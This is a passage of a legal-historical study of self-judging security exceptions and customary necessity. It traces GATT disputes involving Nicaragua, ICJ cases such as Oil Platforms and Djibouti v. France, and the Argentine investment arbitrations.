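The United States then took two measures against Nicaragua and defended them differently. In 1983 it cut Nicaragua's share of its sugar import quota, to reduce the money available for what President Reagan called Nicaragua's military build-up and its support for subversion. Nicaragua challenged the cut before a GATT panel, where the United States said it was neither invoking any exception nor "intending to defend its actions in GATT terms". The panel therefore did not consider Article XXI and found that the cut broke the GATT's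 rules on quotas. The United States let the contracting parties adopt the report, but said it would restore the quota only after the two countries had resolved their wider dispute.

In May 1985 the United States imposed a complete embargo on Nicaragua and invoked Article XXI(b)(iii) of the GATT, which covers war and emergencies. Nicaragua said it was absurd to suggest that a country of its size threatened the United States. The American delegate replied that each contracting party judged what its security required, and that the GATT could neither approve nor disapprove that judgment. India argued that a government invoking the exception should show a "genuine nexus" between its security interests and its trade measure. The EC agreed with the United States that each party should judge for itself, but said that parties must not use this discretion arbitrarily.

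Nicaragua again asked for a panel. The rules then required consensus among the contracting parties to set up a panel, fix its terms of reference (what it could examine) and adopt its report. The United States agreed to a panel only if the panel could not "examine or judge the validity of or motivation for" the US use of Article XXI. The GATT Council set up a panel on those terms in March 1986.

The panel could not examine the American justification, so it could find the United States "neither to be complying with its obligations" nor to be breaching them. Nicaragua could also argue "nullification or impairment", a complaint the GATT allows when a member has lost a benefit it could reasonably expect, even if nobody has broken a rule. The panel declined to rule on whether a security measure could give rise to such a complaint. It reasoned that a ruling would have no practical effect, because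 the United States would not have to withdraw a lawful embargo. Authorising retaliation would not have helped Nicaragua either, since the embargo had already stopped trade in both directions.

Nicaragua, the complainant, blocked adoption of the report because it contained no recommendations, although the United States had recommended adoption. Nicaragua later said that adopting the report would set a precedent denying it the right to have its complaint examined. The United States had already used the consensus rule to get the restriction it wanted on the panel's terms of reference. Sweden's delegate worried that later defendants would ask for the same restriction. The United States lifted the embargo in 1990, citing changed circumstances.

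### The end of the veto

Governments removed the defendant's veto in two stages. In April 1989 they agreed that the Council would set up a panel no later than the second meeting at which a government asked for one, unless the Council decided otherwise. Each panel would have standard terms of reference unless both parties agreed to change them. Yugoslavia benefited from the new rule in 1992, when it complained that the EC had withdrawn its trade preferences during the Yugoslav civil war. The EC cited Article XXI and suggested setting up a panel but "delaying its activation". The Council set up the panel with standard terms, but the panel never did any work because Yugoslavia broke up.

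The second stage began in 1995, when the WTO was created. Under its reverse consensus rule, members adopt a panel report automatically unless a party appeals or all members, including the winner, agree to reject it. A defendant could no longer block a ruling by withholding its vote, and if it had broken a rule, its remaining defence was to show that an exception applied. This made Article XXI more useful to defendants and made panels more likely to interpret it.

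The first test came in 1996, when Congress passed the Helms-Burton Act after Cuba shot down two American civilian aircraft. The act let American citizens sue foreign companies in American courts for dealing in property Cuba had confiscated, and barred people involved with such property from entering the United States. The EC asked for a panel, saying it objected to the act's reach beyond American territory, not to its aims. The United States said the WTO managed trade relations, not "diplomatic or security relations", and that a panel would pose serious risks to the new organisation. The United States could delay the panel by only one meeting, and members set one up with standard terms in November 1996.

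The two sides then negotiated, and in 1997 the EC asked the panel to suspend its work, while the United States agreed to consult Congress about exempting the EC from the act. The panel's authority lapsed in April 1998 without a ruling. By then the EC could have obtained a report that the United States could not block, but it preferred an uncertain promise of an exemption.

In the 1980s Nicaragua asked the GATT to limit American use of the exception, but in 1999 it invoked Article XXI itself. It had taxed goods from Honduras and Colombia in response to a treaty between them on maritime boundaries. In 2000 it argued that the government applying a security measure "should be the sole judge" of its essential interests. WTO members set up a panel at Colombia's request, but nobody was ever appointed to it.

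### How often governments invoked the exception

The 2019 WTO panel searched GATT and WTO records from 1 January 1948 to 6 June 2017 for discussions of Article XXI. It gave no total, but it described 17 episodes under separate headings, two of them about American restrictions on Cuba. Eleven arose from hostility between governments. The other six concerned ordinary trade, such as Austrian limits on penicillin imports and Brazilian licences for importing lithium compounds and nitrocellulose. The United States had imposed the measures in eight of the 17.

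The figure counts arguments about the exception, not uses of it. It includes the 1951 break with Czechoslovakia and the 1983 sugar quota, although the United States did not invoke Article XXI in either case. It excludes measures that governments notified under the article without provoking debate, and disputes with countries that had not yet joined the GATT, such as Ghana's boycott of Portugal in 1961. It also excludes sanctions that nobody raised at the GATT. The United States said in 1986 that there had been many of these, and that their targets had tacitly recognised that the GATT could not help.

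### A norm of restraint, or other ways out

The panel observed that most uses of the paragraph on war and emergencies had concerned armed conflict or acute crisis, not "protectionism under the guise of a security issue". It concluded that members had generally exercised restraint, though it gave this no legal significance. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free trade, goes further, saying that for more than seven decades members invoked the exception only in truly exceptional circumstances because they did not want to upset the balance between security and trade. That account would support the chairman's 1947 remark about the atmosphere.

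The dairy dispute is good evidence for a norm against using the exception. American officials had a statute that used the exception's language, but they declined to plead it because they expected other countries to copy them. This fear of precedent depends on reciprocity, since American farmers sold abroad and would have lost sales under a wider exception. The reactions to Sweden's quotas and Austria's penicillin limits are also evidence for the norm, because governments did not accept a security label as sufficient when the goods were ordinary. A GATT review group told Austria in 1971 that other countries managed without such restrictions. But Austria kept some of them until 1990, so the disapproval had a limited effect.

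Another, less flattering explanation is that governments seldom needed the exception. Until 1989 a government could refuse a panel or restrict its terms, and until 1995 it could block the panel's report. A government that wanted to protect an industry could use the GATT's provision for emergency action against imports, or ask for a waiver, as the United States did for its farm restrictions in 1955. The United States obtained a formal release from its obligations to Czechoslovakia, and in the sugar case it accepted an adverse report and ignored it. Some of the most likely targets of embargoes, including the Soviet Union, were outside the GATT.

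The two readings seem to fit different kinds of measure. The norm was real for protectionist measures, where governments criticised one another's security claims and the American government gave up one of its own. It is much harder to find in political conflicts. The United States, the EC, Canada and Australia imposed the embargoes they wanted and described the exception in terms that left panels nothing to review. Reciprocity did little to restrain them, because Nicaragua could not retaliate against the United States. In 1986 Hungary's delegate appealed to their conscience, remarking that the most powerful trading nations should show the greatest self-restraint.

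Governments lost their veto over rulings in 1995. If the veto had been the only reason they refrained from invoking the exception, they should have invoked it more often afterwards, but security claims became common only after 2017. *The National Security Exception at the WTO* (Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis, 2024) describes the exception as "practically in hibernation until recently". This favours the norm as an explanation, but not decisively. The Cold War had ended, so there were fewer hostile governments to embargo, and both sides in the Helms-Burton case had reasons to settle while they didn't know how a panel would rule. A ruling for the United States would have shown every member how easily it could use the exception, and a ruling against it might have led Congress to turn against the WTO.

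## Courts refuse to imply self-judgment: Nicaragua, customary necessity and the Argentine awards, 1986–2010

In April 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the ICJ over attacks on its ports and American support for the contras, the armed opponents of its government. After the United States imposed an embargo in May 1985, Nicaragua challenged it at both the ICJ and the GATT. The GATT panel's terms of reference kept it from examining the American security claim. The ICJ had no such restriction. It examined the claim and rejected it on 27 June 1986.

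### The word "necessary" in Nicaragua v. United States

Part of Nicaragua's case rested on a treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation that it had signed with the United States in 1956. The treaty guaranteed freedom of commerce and navigation between them, but did not preclude measures "necessary to protect" a party's "essential security interests". Another article gave the Court jurisdiction over any dispute about the treaty's interpretation or application.

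The United States had relied on the exception in its early pleadings, when it argued that the Court had no jurisdiction. After losing that argument in November 1984, it told the Court that the judgment was "clearly and manifestly erroneous" and took no further part in the case. So nobody appeared in 1985 to argue that the Court should give any weight to the United States' view of its own security.

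The ICJ (1986) gave two reasons why it could decide whether the exception in the 1956 treaty applied. First, the exception was itself an article of the treaty, so a dispute about it was a dispute about the treaty's interpretation or application. Second, the exception used only the word "necessary", whereas Article XXI of the GATT, which already existed when the treaty was drafted, covers action that a party "considers necessary".

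These reasons have different implications for a clause that does contain "considers". The Court's argument about the treaty's structure would bring such a clause within its jurisdiction too, because the clause would also be an article of the treaty. But the comparison with the GATT suggests that the extra words might keep judges out. The Court did not have to choose between these implications because it had no GATT clause before it, and governments that wanted no review of GATT Article XXI could later quote the comparison in their favour.

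The Court then said it had to assess whether the risk to essential security interests was reasonable, and whether the measures were "not merely useful but 'necessary'". President Reagan had declared Nicaragua a threat to American national security on 1 May 1985, but American forces had mined Nicaragua's harbours early in 1984, and the declaration could not justify earlier actions. In any case, the Court thought that the mining and the attacks on ports and oil installations could not possibly have been necessary.

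The embargo was harder to judge, because it was an economic measure of the kind the treaty dealt with and the president had expressly justified it on security grounds. The Court found no evidence of how Nicaragua's policies had become a threat in May 1985, after four years in which they had stayed the same and the United States had kept criticising them. It held by twelve votes to three that the embargo and the attacks broke the treaty's guarantee of free commerce and navigation. The vote on the mining was fourteen to one.

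This reasoning about the embargo let the Court test the American claim without ranking American interests. But it is not conclusive, because a government may tolerate a danger for four years before deciding it has grown too serious. Had American lawyers been in court, they could have made that argument and might have offered evidence for it.

The judgment did Nicaragua little practical good. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply, and in 1991 a new Nicaraguan government dropped the claim for compensation. The judgment had more effect on the law, where it reversed the presumption in favour of self-judgment that Robert Wilson had still held in 1929. A government that claimed self-judgment now had to show that the treaty's text provided for it.

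The Court did not mention a presumption against self-judgment, but Schill and Briese give a reason for one. States take on obligations in order to cooperate, so a right to opt out on one's own assessment has to be stated clearly. The United States negotiated the 1956 treaty nine years after its delegates had fought over the words "it considers" in the GATT. This weakens the objection that governments of the 1950s, used to the older practice, thought security so plainly their own affair that they saw no need to write it down. The objection has some force for the arbitration treaties of 1903.

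### Oil Platforms and the treaty with Iran

The United States had signed a similar treaty with Iran in 1955, with an almost identically worded exception. Both governments later invoked the treaty in a dispute over events late in the Iran–Iraq war, when Iran and Iraq were attacking merchant ships in the Persian Gulf. On 16 October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag. Three days later American destroyers attacked an Iranian offshore oil complex. In April 1988 an American warship struck a mine near Bahrain, and the United States destroyed two more complexes. Iran sued in 1992, claiming that the attacks had violated the treaty's guarantee of freedom of commerce.

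The United States argued that the exception should be tested by its own terms, and that a measure could be necessary for its security without meeting the conditions of lawful self-defence. The ICJ (2003) disagreed. It noted that the treaty opened with a promise of "firm and enduring peace and sincere friendship", which would hardly be consistent with a right to use unlawful force. It also applied the Vienna Convention rule that interpreters must take account of other international law binding on the parties.

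The Americans therefore had to prove that Iran had made an armed attack on them, that their response was necessary and proportionate, and that the platforms were a legitimate military target. To show that Iran had fired the missile that hit the *Sea Isle City*, they produced satellite images of missile sites, an expert's report based on fragments from earlier attacks, and the testimony of two Kuwaiti officers. Iran replied that the sites were out of use and that Iraq might have fired the missile. The Court found the American evidence insufficient. It also noted that the United States had never complained to Iran about military activity on the platforms, and that its forces had attacked one of them only as a "target of opportunity". If the United States had thought it necessary to destroy that platform, it would probably have planned the attack.

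The Court loosely described the exception as allowing a party to take measures "which it considers to be 'necessary'", wording that the treaty did not contain. But it immediately repeated its 1986 holding that necessity was not purely a matter for the party's own judgment, and concluded that necessity "may thus be assessed by the Court". It allowed a party no discretion in judging whether the use of force was necessary.

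Iran still lost, because the Court found that the attacks had not interfered with commerce between the two countries. The platforms hit in 1987 were under repair, and an American embargo had stopped the oil trade by 1988. The United States had therefore not breached the treaty and needed no exception. Yet the Court had considered the exception first, because it thought the two governments had really been arguing about the use of force. Ochoa Ruiz and Salamanca (2018) call that choice controversial. It affects the weight of the ruling, since the result did not depend on what the Court decided about security.

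The vote is a poor guide for the same reason. In the ICJ's *Oil Platforms Decision of the Court* (2003), the judges found by fourteen votes to two that the American attacks could not be justified as necessary, but the same vote also rejected Iran's claim. Kooijmans wrote in *Separate Opinion of Judge Kooijmans* that he voted as he did because there was no effect on commerce, and another judge in the majority expressly disagreed with the finding on necessity.

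The Court has nonetheless kept to its reading of the clause. Iran sued again in 2018, after the United States left the agreement on Iran's nuclear programme and reimposed sanctions. *Self-Judging Security Exception Clause as a Kind of Carte Blanche* (2022) notes the Court's remark that nothing in the treaty excluded national security from its jurisdiction. The Court ordered the United States to stop obstructing exports of medicine, food and aircraft safety parts to Iran. In another case, it confirmed in 2019 that the exception was a defence on the merits, not a bar to jurisdiction. It rejected that defence in 2023 because the United States had asserted but not shown that its measures were necessary.

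On the day of the 2018 order, the United States announced that it was ending the treaty. It had also given Nicaragua notice of termination on the day it imposed the embargo. Both treaties required a year's notice, so neither termination could justify what the United States had already done. But a state can still leave a treaty that does not let it be its own judge.

### Customary necessity

A state can also plead necessity even if the treaty contains no exception. Customary international law, the unwritten law that arises from what states do and accept as binding, has long allowed a state in extreme danger to excuse a breach. The International Law Commission set out the conditions in Article 25 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility, which bars a state from invoking necessity unless all of them are met.

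The leading case, *Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros Project* (1997), predates the final text, so the ICJ judged Hungary's plea of necessity using the Commission's earlier draft of the same conditions. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo on the Czechoslovak side and Nagymaros on the Hungarian side. Hungary suspended work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and abandoned it that October, pleading a "state of ecological necessity".

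A state that pleads necessity must show a grave and imminent peril to an essential interest. When the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, the British government bombed the wreck, outside its territorial waters, to burn the oil before more of it reached the coast. Oil was already leaking, so the danger was serious and immediate, and no other government protested. In the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case, Hungary feared that dams on the Danube would harm the wells that supply Budapest and the wetlands along the river. The International Court of Justice accepted that the environment was an essential interest, but held that fear of a possible peril was not enough. A distant danger may count as imminent, but only if it is certain at the time that it will come about. In 1989, when Hungary suspended work on the project, the effects of the dams were still uncertain.

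A state cannot plead necessity if it had another lawful way to protect its interest, even a more expensive or less convenient one. The Court thought Hungary could have protected the wells by other methods, such as putting gravel into the riverbed downstream of the dam.

A measure defended as necessary must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community as a whole. Only this condition requires a court to look at the other side's losses.

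A state cannot plead necessity if the obligation it breached excludes that plea. Some obligations are meant for emergencies and would be worthless if an emergency excused them. Rules on the treatment of prisoners of war are an example, because the governments that wrote them had the pressures of war in mind.

A state cannot plead necessity if it helped to create the danger. In the Commission's view, its contribution must be substantial, not merely incidental, to rule out the plea. The Court held that Hungary would have failed on this ground too. Hungary had signed the treaty knowing much about the likely effects, and in February 1989 it had agreed to speed up the works that it stopped three months later.

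The Court said that these conditions were cumulative and that the state invoking necessity "is not the sole judge" of whether it has met them. It did not explain this at length, but the reason seems to be that a state can plead customary necessity against almost any obligation. If its own opinion were enough, almost every treaty would contain an unwritten self-judging clause that the other party had never agreed to and had no chance to ask for anything in return for.

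The Court added that a successful plea would only have relieved Hungary of responsibility for failing to comply with the treaty. Hungary itself accepted that it would still owe its partner compensation.

### Argentina's crisis before five tribunals

Argentina invoked both defences after its economy collapsed. In the early 1990s it had privatised its gas industry and fixed the peso at one to the dollar. To attract foreign buyers, it promised that companies could calculate their tariffs in dollars and raise them in line with American prices. In December 2001 the government restricted bank withdrawals and rioters looted shops. Five men held the presidency in less than two weeks. In January 2002 an emergency law ended the fixed exchange rate, converted the gas tariffs into pesos at one to one, and froze them. The peso soon lost about two-thirds of its value, and the companies' dollar income fell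 with it.

American shareholders in Argentine companies took Argentina to arbitration under the 1991 investment treaty between the United States and Argentina. Article XI did not preclude measures "necessary for" public order or for a party's essential security interests. Argentina argued that the article was self-judging and that the customary-law defence of necessity excused its conduct in any case. In the CMS case it claimed to be free to decide when, and to what extent, an emergency required extraordinary measures. In later cases it conceded that a tribunal could check whether it had acted in good faith.

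None of the tribunals accepted that Article XI was self-judging. The CMS tribunal said that states which want to judge such measures for themselves "do so expressly", and the Enron tribunal described a presumption against self-judgment. Argentina pointed out that the United States now regarded exceptions of this kind as self-judging, as American officials had begun to say after the Nicaragua judgment. The Sempra tribunal replied that even if this was the current American interpretation, it would not necessarily govern the treaty. Tribunals also agreed that an economic crisis, and not only a military threat, could endanger essential security interests.

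The American position would have hurt American investors. Louis Sohn had warned in 1960 that the self-judging reservation would do the same. Argentina's argument failed because the American negotiators of the 1991 treaty had not written in the discretion that their government later claimed.

The tribunals then had to decide for themselves whether the emergency measures had been necessary, and they disagreed. The results of five cases are below. Continental Casualty was an insurer whose Argentine subsidiary had lost money on deposits and government debt. The other four claimants had invested in gas.

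| Case | Award | Sum awarded | Argentina's necessity defence | Annulment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMS | May 2005 | $133.2 million | Rejected | Partial, September 2007; the sum stood |
| LG&E | Liability October 2006, damages July 2007 | $57.4 million | Accepted for 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003 | None |
| Enron | May 2007 | $106.2 million | Rejected | Necessity findings and the sum, July 2010 |
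| Sempra | September 2007 | $128.25 million | Rejected | Whole award, June 2010 |
| Continental Casualty | September 2008 | $2.8 million | Accepted for most measures | Refused, September 2011 |

The CMS and LG&E tribunals considered the same law and the same crisis. The CMS tribunal judged the crisis severe but short of total economic and social collapse. It noted that economists had proposed alternatives, including adopting the dollar outright or subsidising the people and industries worst affected. Without deciding which policy was best, it found that the government had not taken the only course open to it. It also found that Argentine policies over several years had contributed significantly to the crisis.

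The LG&E tribunal found that Argentina had faced the highest degree of public disorder and a threat to its survival. It accepted that the government could have drafted its recovery plan in several ways, but held that the government needed some general plan and that any such plan had to deal with utility tariffs. It required the investors to prove that Argentina had contributed to the crisis, and found that they had not done so. It therefore excused Argentina for almost seventeen months, until the eve of the presidential election of April 2003, and awarded damages only for losses outside that period.

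Much of the disagreement comes from how broadly each tribunal described the measure. There may have been no alternative to "an economic recovery plan", but there were certainly alternatives to "converting gas tariffs at one peso to the dollar and leaving them there", as there are to almost any specific economic policy. Article 25 doesn't specify which description to use. The choice of arbitrators doesn't explain the disagreement, because two of them joined decisions that went opposite ways. Francisco Rezek, a former ICJ judge, sat on both the CMS and LG&E tribunals, and Albert Jan van den Berg sat on both the LG&E and Enron tribunals.

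The burden of proof also mattered, because the side that has to prove a disputed point is likely to lose. Historians still argue about how much the fixed exchange rate, government borrowing, the International Monetary Fund and shocks from abroad each contributed to the collapse.

### The exception and the excuse

Argentina asked for annulment of the CMS award. The tribunal had sat under the rules of the World Bank's arbitration centre, which allow no appeal. A committee of three can annul an award only on a few grounds, such as a manifest excess of the tribunal's powers or a failure to give reasons, and a mistake of law is not one of them.

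The CMS committee found that the tribunal had confused the treaty exception with customary necessity. The tribunal had examined Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility at length, found its conditions unmet, and treated that as settling whether Article XI applied. The committee included James Crawford, who had overseen the completion of the articles on state responsibility.

The committee explained that Article XI is a threshold. If a measure falls within it, the treaty's substantive obligations do not apply to that measure, so the government has not breached them. Article 25 is an excuse, which a tribunal considers only after finding a breach. Similarly, a delivery firm whose contract exempts days when the road is flooded does not breach it by failing to deliver on such a day, while a firm without that term does, and can only ask a court to excuse the breach.

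Three practical consequences follow. First, a tribunal must decide whether the exception covers the measure before it considers whether to excuse a breach. Second, Article XI requires that a measure be necessary, but not that it be the only way or that it spare the other state's essential interests. Third, the Commission's articles leave open whether a state that successfully pleads customary necessity must still pay for the loss it caused, whereas the committee held that no compensation could be due for as long as Article XI applied, because there was no breach to compensate.

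The committee said that these errors could have decided the case and that it would have had to reconsider the award if it had been a court of appeal. But the tribunal had applied Article XI, however "cryptically and defectively", so it had not exceeded its powers. The committee annulled only a separate finding about Argentina's contractual undertakings. Argentina still owed $133.2 million on reasoning that the committee had called manifestly wrong. It settled the debt in 2013, in bonds and at a discount.

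Three years later the Sempra committee annulled an entire award for a very similar error. The Sempra tribunal had said that the treaty exception was inseparable from the customary standard, and that it did not need to examine Article XI separately once the customary defence had failed. The committee accepted that customary law may help an interpreter with an undefined word such as "necessary", but held that it does not supply a compulsory definition and that the tribunal had failed to apply the law the parties had chosen. The two awards are not quite identical, but the distinction between applying a provision badly and not applying it is a thin basis for annulling a $128 million award.

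The Enron committee annulled the necessity findings on another ground. It thought that the tribunal had relied on an economist's report to decide whether Argentina's measures were "the only way", without deciding what that legal phrase meant. Read literally, the phrase would mean that a government with two possible responses to a genuine emergency could not plead necessity for either. The committee said the tribunal had not decided whether an alternative had to work as well as the measure chosen, who should judge that, or whether the government deserved some latitude. It had also not decided whether to judge with hindsight or on what the government could reasonably have known at the time.

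### What "it considers" would have changed

A self-judging clause calls for a different kind of review from customary necessity because it is an exception rather than an excuse. Customary necessity applies without the other state's agreement, so it has to be narrow and a court has to check every part of it. A treaty exception is part of what both sides agreed. When they also agree that each may act on what it "considers" necessary, a tribunal that requires a measure to be the only way or the best way to respond takes away discretion they gave each other.

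A tribunal applying a self-judging clause would ask whether Argentine ministers honestly believed in January 2002 that they had to end the dollar tariffs, and whether doing so had a sensible connection with stopping the collapse. It would not have to settle the economists' argument about dollars and subsidies. Two of the Enron committee's questions would be easy to answer, because the government would judge the alternatives and the relevant time would be when it made its decision.

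Argentina would probably have passed this test for the early months of 2002, but the later years are more doubtful. The economy grew by more than 8 per cent in both 2003 and 2004 while household gas tariffs stayed largely frozen, and a government that keeps citing an emergency after it has ended can be accused of having some other purpose. A self-judging clause would also not have protected Argentina from every question about its own part in causing the crisis. The clause would contain no condition about contribution, but a government that brought on a crisis to escape its contracts would not be acting in good faith.

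The LG&E tribunal wrote that if Article XI had been self-judging, it would still have reviewed Argentina's decision for good faith, and that such a review "does not significantly differ from the substantive analysis presented here". That may be true of its own analysis, which gave the government a good deal of latitude, but it cannot be true of the CMS tribunal's. That tribunal required Argentina's measures to be the only way out of the crisis, a test that an honest and reasonable government could easily fail.

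The Continental Casualty tribunal showed that even an ordinary exception leaves a government some room for judgment. Article XI did not contain "it considers", and the tribunal decided for itself whether the measures were necessary. But it allowed the government a significant margin, remarking that "a time of grave crisis is not the time for nice judgments". It took its test of necessity from trade law, where panels consider how much a measure contributes to its aim and whether a less harmful alternative was reasonably available. Under this test, it excused the bank freeze and the end of the fixed exchange rate. It awarded $2.8 million of the roughly $112 million claimed, for a restructuring of treasury bills that came only in December 2004, after the worst of the crisis had passed.

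The tribunal gave this latitude as deference, and the CMS tribunal had given much less under the same words three years earlier. A government that wanted to be sure of such latitude had to write it into the treaty, as the United States was already doing in its new treaties. The tribunals' remarks about good-faith review of self-judging clauses did not affect the Argentine awards, because Article XI lacked the words that would have required such review.

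## Djibouti v. France and the duty to give reasons, 2008

The International Court of Justice first reviewed a state's use of a clause with self-judging wording in *Certain Questions of Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters* (2008), a dispute over France's refusal to hand over a criminal file to Djibouti, its former colony. The court had avoided ruling on self-judging clauses in the 1950s, and the clauses in the Nicaraguan and Iranian treaties had no such wording.

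### The Borrel file

Bernard Borrel, a French judge advising Djibouti's Ministry of Justice, died in October 1995. His charred body was found 80 kilometres from the capital. A Djiboutian investigation concluded that he had killed himself. In France, new forensic reports cast doubt on suicide, and judges opened a murder inquiry in 1997. A former officer of the Djiboutian presidential guard told them that several Djiboutians were involved, including Ismaël Omar Guelleh, who was president by the time the ICJ heard the case.

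In a 1986 convention, France and Djibouti agreed to give each other "the widest measure of mutual assistance" in criminal proceedings. French judges used the convention three times to pursue their inquiry in Djibouti, and Djibouti cooperated each time. In 2004 Djibouti asked for the 35-volume French investigation file. Sophie Clément, the investigating judge in Paris, refused because the request was not in the form the convention required. The French Ministry of Justice sent documents explaining how to make a proper request. In November a Djiboutian judge opened a new inquiry and sent a letter rogatory, a court's formal request for evidence held in another country.

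French officials at first seemed willing to comply. On 6 January 2005 the defence minister told the justice minister that she did not oppose handing over part of the file, excluding the declassified defence secrets. Later that month a senior justice official told Djibouti's ambassador that he had asked for a copy to be sent by the end of February, and the foreign ministry announced that it would be sent soon.

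On 8 February Clément refused. She relied on Article 2(c), which lets a state refuse if it "considers" that complying is likely to harm its security or other essential interests. In a note to the Paris prosecutor, she wrote that ministries had declassified intelligence documents for her inquiry, and that sending the file would indirectly deliver them to "a foreign political authority". She thought this would endanger French agents.

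Djibouti did not receive this note. In June the French ambassador wrote only that France was "not in a position to comply with this request". France later claimed that its justice ministry had sent a letter on 31 May citing Article 2(c), but Djibouti denied receiving it, and France could not prove that it was delivered. Djibouti learned Clément's reasons in July 2007 from France's written defence at the ICJ.

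Djibouti brought the case in January 2006 by inviting France to accept the Court's jurisdiction for this dispute alone, and France agreed. The self-judging clause could therefore affect only the merits, unlike the French self-judging reservation in *Norwegian Loans*, which had left the Court without jurisdiction.

### The review of France's refusal

France argued that Article 2(c) gave a state exclusive discretion to decide whether a request threatened its interests. Djibouti accepted that the discretion was wide but said a state must use it reasonably and in good faith. It doubted that intelligence documents could still endanger France after ministers had declassified them, and it thought French officials could have removed a few pages from the file.

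The two governments' positions were closer than this suggests. *Declaration of Judge Keith* (Keith, 2008) records that France's lawyers accepted that the doctrines of abuse of rights and misuse of power might apply. The Court therefore did not face a firm claim to be free from review, like the one the United States made in 1960.

The International Court of Justice held that Article 2 gave a state "a very considerable discretion", but that the state must exercise it in good faith, as Article 26 of the Vienna Convention requires. In 1957 Norway had conceded that the French reservation was subject to the same duty. The Court said good faith required France to show that its reasons for refusing were among those Article 2 allowed. The mutual assistance convention also required the person refusing to have authority to do so under French law.

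Djibouti argued that a single investigating judge should not decide what a nation's essential interests were. The ICJ accepted a 2006 Paris Court of Appeal ruling that this decision belonged to the investigating judge alone. The ICJ then quoted six sentences from Clément's note and found that her reasons came within Article 2(c). It noted that she had not explained why she could not send the file with some documents removed. French lawyers told the Court that the intelligence information appeared throughout all 35 volumes, but the Court did not examine this claim.

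Djibouti's other arguments failed. Its own cooperation with French judges did not entitle it to the same treatment, because each request had to be assessed on its own terms. A 1977 friendship treaty could influence how the Court read the convention but could not stop France from using an exception in it. The official's letter of January 2005 was not a binding promise, since only the investigating judge could release the file.

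The Court reviewed the reason only lightly, checking that it was of a kind the clause allowed but not asking how likely the harm was or whether Clément had other motives. A government that gave a false reason of an allowed kind would probably pass such a review unless other evidence in the record exposed it.

### Judge Keith's closer reading

Keith, a judge from New Zealand, agreed with the Court's decision but thought that Clément had misapplied Article 2(c). He asked whether she had used the power for its purpose under the convention and had disregarded irrelevant matters. He pointed out that she had described Djibouti's new inquiry as an apparent abuse of process and had mentioned that a Djiboutian official had ignored a summons, neither of which concerned French security.

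Clément had also made her finding of harm "only in the most general terms", although she had read the documents. There were 25 documents, about 50 pages in all, and the defence minister had been willing to release the rest of the file. The French lawyer who told the Court that their contents permeated the whole record admitted he had not seen them. Keith thought this was a plain case for inviting Djibouti to narrow its request.

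He anticipated the objection that this was too strict for a clause with such wide discretion. He replied that he had not reviewed the assessment of French interests, only whether Clément had respected the convention's purpose. This is convincing for the irrelevant complaints, although he accepted that she might have mentioned them only as background. It is less convincing for the suggestion that she should have released part of the file. Asking whether withholding 50 pages would have protected France as well as withholding 35 volumes comes close to asking whether the full refusal was necessary, which Article 2(c) leaves to the state.

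Keith concluded that France still owed Djibouti a proper decision, but he would not have ordered France to do anything. Djibouti had not asked about the grounds for the refusal after the ambassador's letter.

### The breach of Article 17

Article 17 of the convention provides that "[r]easons shall be given for any refusal of mutual assistance". The Court found unanimously that France had breached it. France argued that Djibouti had known all along that France was relying on Article 2(c), but the Court held that neither information from the press nor reasons Djibouti learned during the litigation, long after the refusal, satisfied Article 17.

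France also claimed that citing Article 2(c) was a sufficient reason. The International Court of Justice replied that even if Djibouti had received the letter of 31 May, a "bare reference" to the article would not have been enough. The Court said "some brief further explanation was called for" because an explanation lets the refusing state substantiate its good faith and may help the other state change its request to avoid the obstacle. Keith added that having to give reasons disciplines the official who makes the decision.

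The Court could establish this breach much more easily than it could review the refusal itself. Article 17 does not contain the word "considers", so France had no discretion over whether to give reasons. The Court needed only to read the letters that France could prove it had sent. To judge the refusal properly, it would have needed the intelligence documents, and it acknowledged that it had "no knowledge of the contents" of the file.

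Others can also check a written reason against the list of permitted reasons, what other officials wrote at the time, and what the government does later. Keith made most of these checks on a note of a few paragraphs, without seeing any secrets. Clément's note also helped France, because it was the only statement of reasons the Court relied on when it upheld the refusal. If she had written as little as the ambassador did, France would have had great difficulty showing that its reasons were permitted.

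But the breach had almost no consequences. The Court rejected Djibouti's argument that a refusal without reasons was invalid, because Articles 2 and 17 imposed distinct obligations and the convention did not make one depend on the other. France could therefore still rely on Article 2(c). The Court did not order France to publish its reasons, which were already public, or to hand over an edited file. It held that its finding of a breach was sufficient satisfaction, and by fifteen votes to one it rejected Djibouti's remaining claims.

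There is a good argument for separating the two articles. A ministry's failure to send a letter of explanation does not remove a danger to intelligence agents, and a state should not have to expose them as a penalty for poor administration. But under this ruling, a state that refuses without explanation risks only a declaration that it should have explained, and only if the other state can take it to court. A middle course would be to treat a failure to give reasons as evidence about good faith.

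### Reports on self-defence

The ICJ had taken this middle course in *Nicaragua v. United States*. Article 51 of the UN Charter requires a state that uses force in self-defence to report its measures to the Security Council immediately. The United States had not reported its actions against Nicaragua. The Court said that the absence of a report might indicate whether the state was itself convinced that it was acting in self-defence, but did not treat it as enough to defeat the claim.

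States seldom sent these reports before the 1986 judgment and have sent them much more often since. The judgment is a plausible cause, because governments learned from it that silence could count against them, but the end of the Cold War also made the Security Council more active. Some states have reported very little about the limits of the action they were taking. In October 2001 the United States reported that it had begun military action in Afghanistan and added that it might find that its self-defence required action against "other organizations and other States".

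### Notices of emergency

Human rights treaties that let a state suspend some rights in an emergency also require it to explain why. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a government must keep the Secretary General of the Council of Europe fully informed of its measures and its reasons. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, requires a state to tell the other parties immediately which provisions it is suspending and why. Both also require the state to say when the suspension ends.

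These notices can bind the state that sends them. In the 1990s Turkey notified the Council of Europe that it was suspending rights in its south-eastern provinces. When police in Ankara held six Kurdish politicians without bringing them before a judge, Turkey tried to rely on that notice. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1997 that the notice did not cover Ankara, and that Turkey had violated the politicians' rights.

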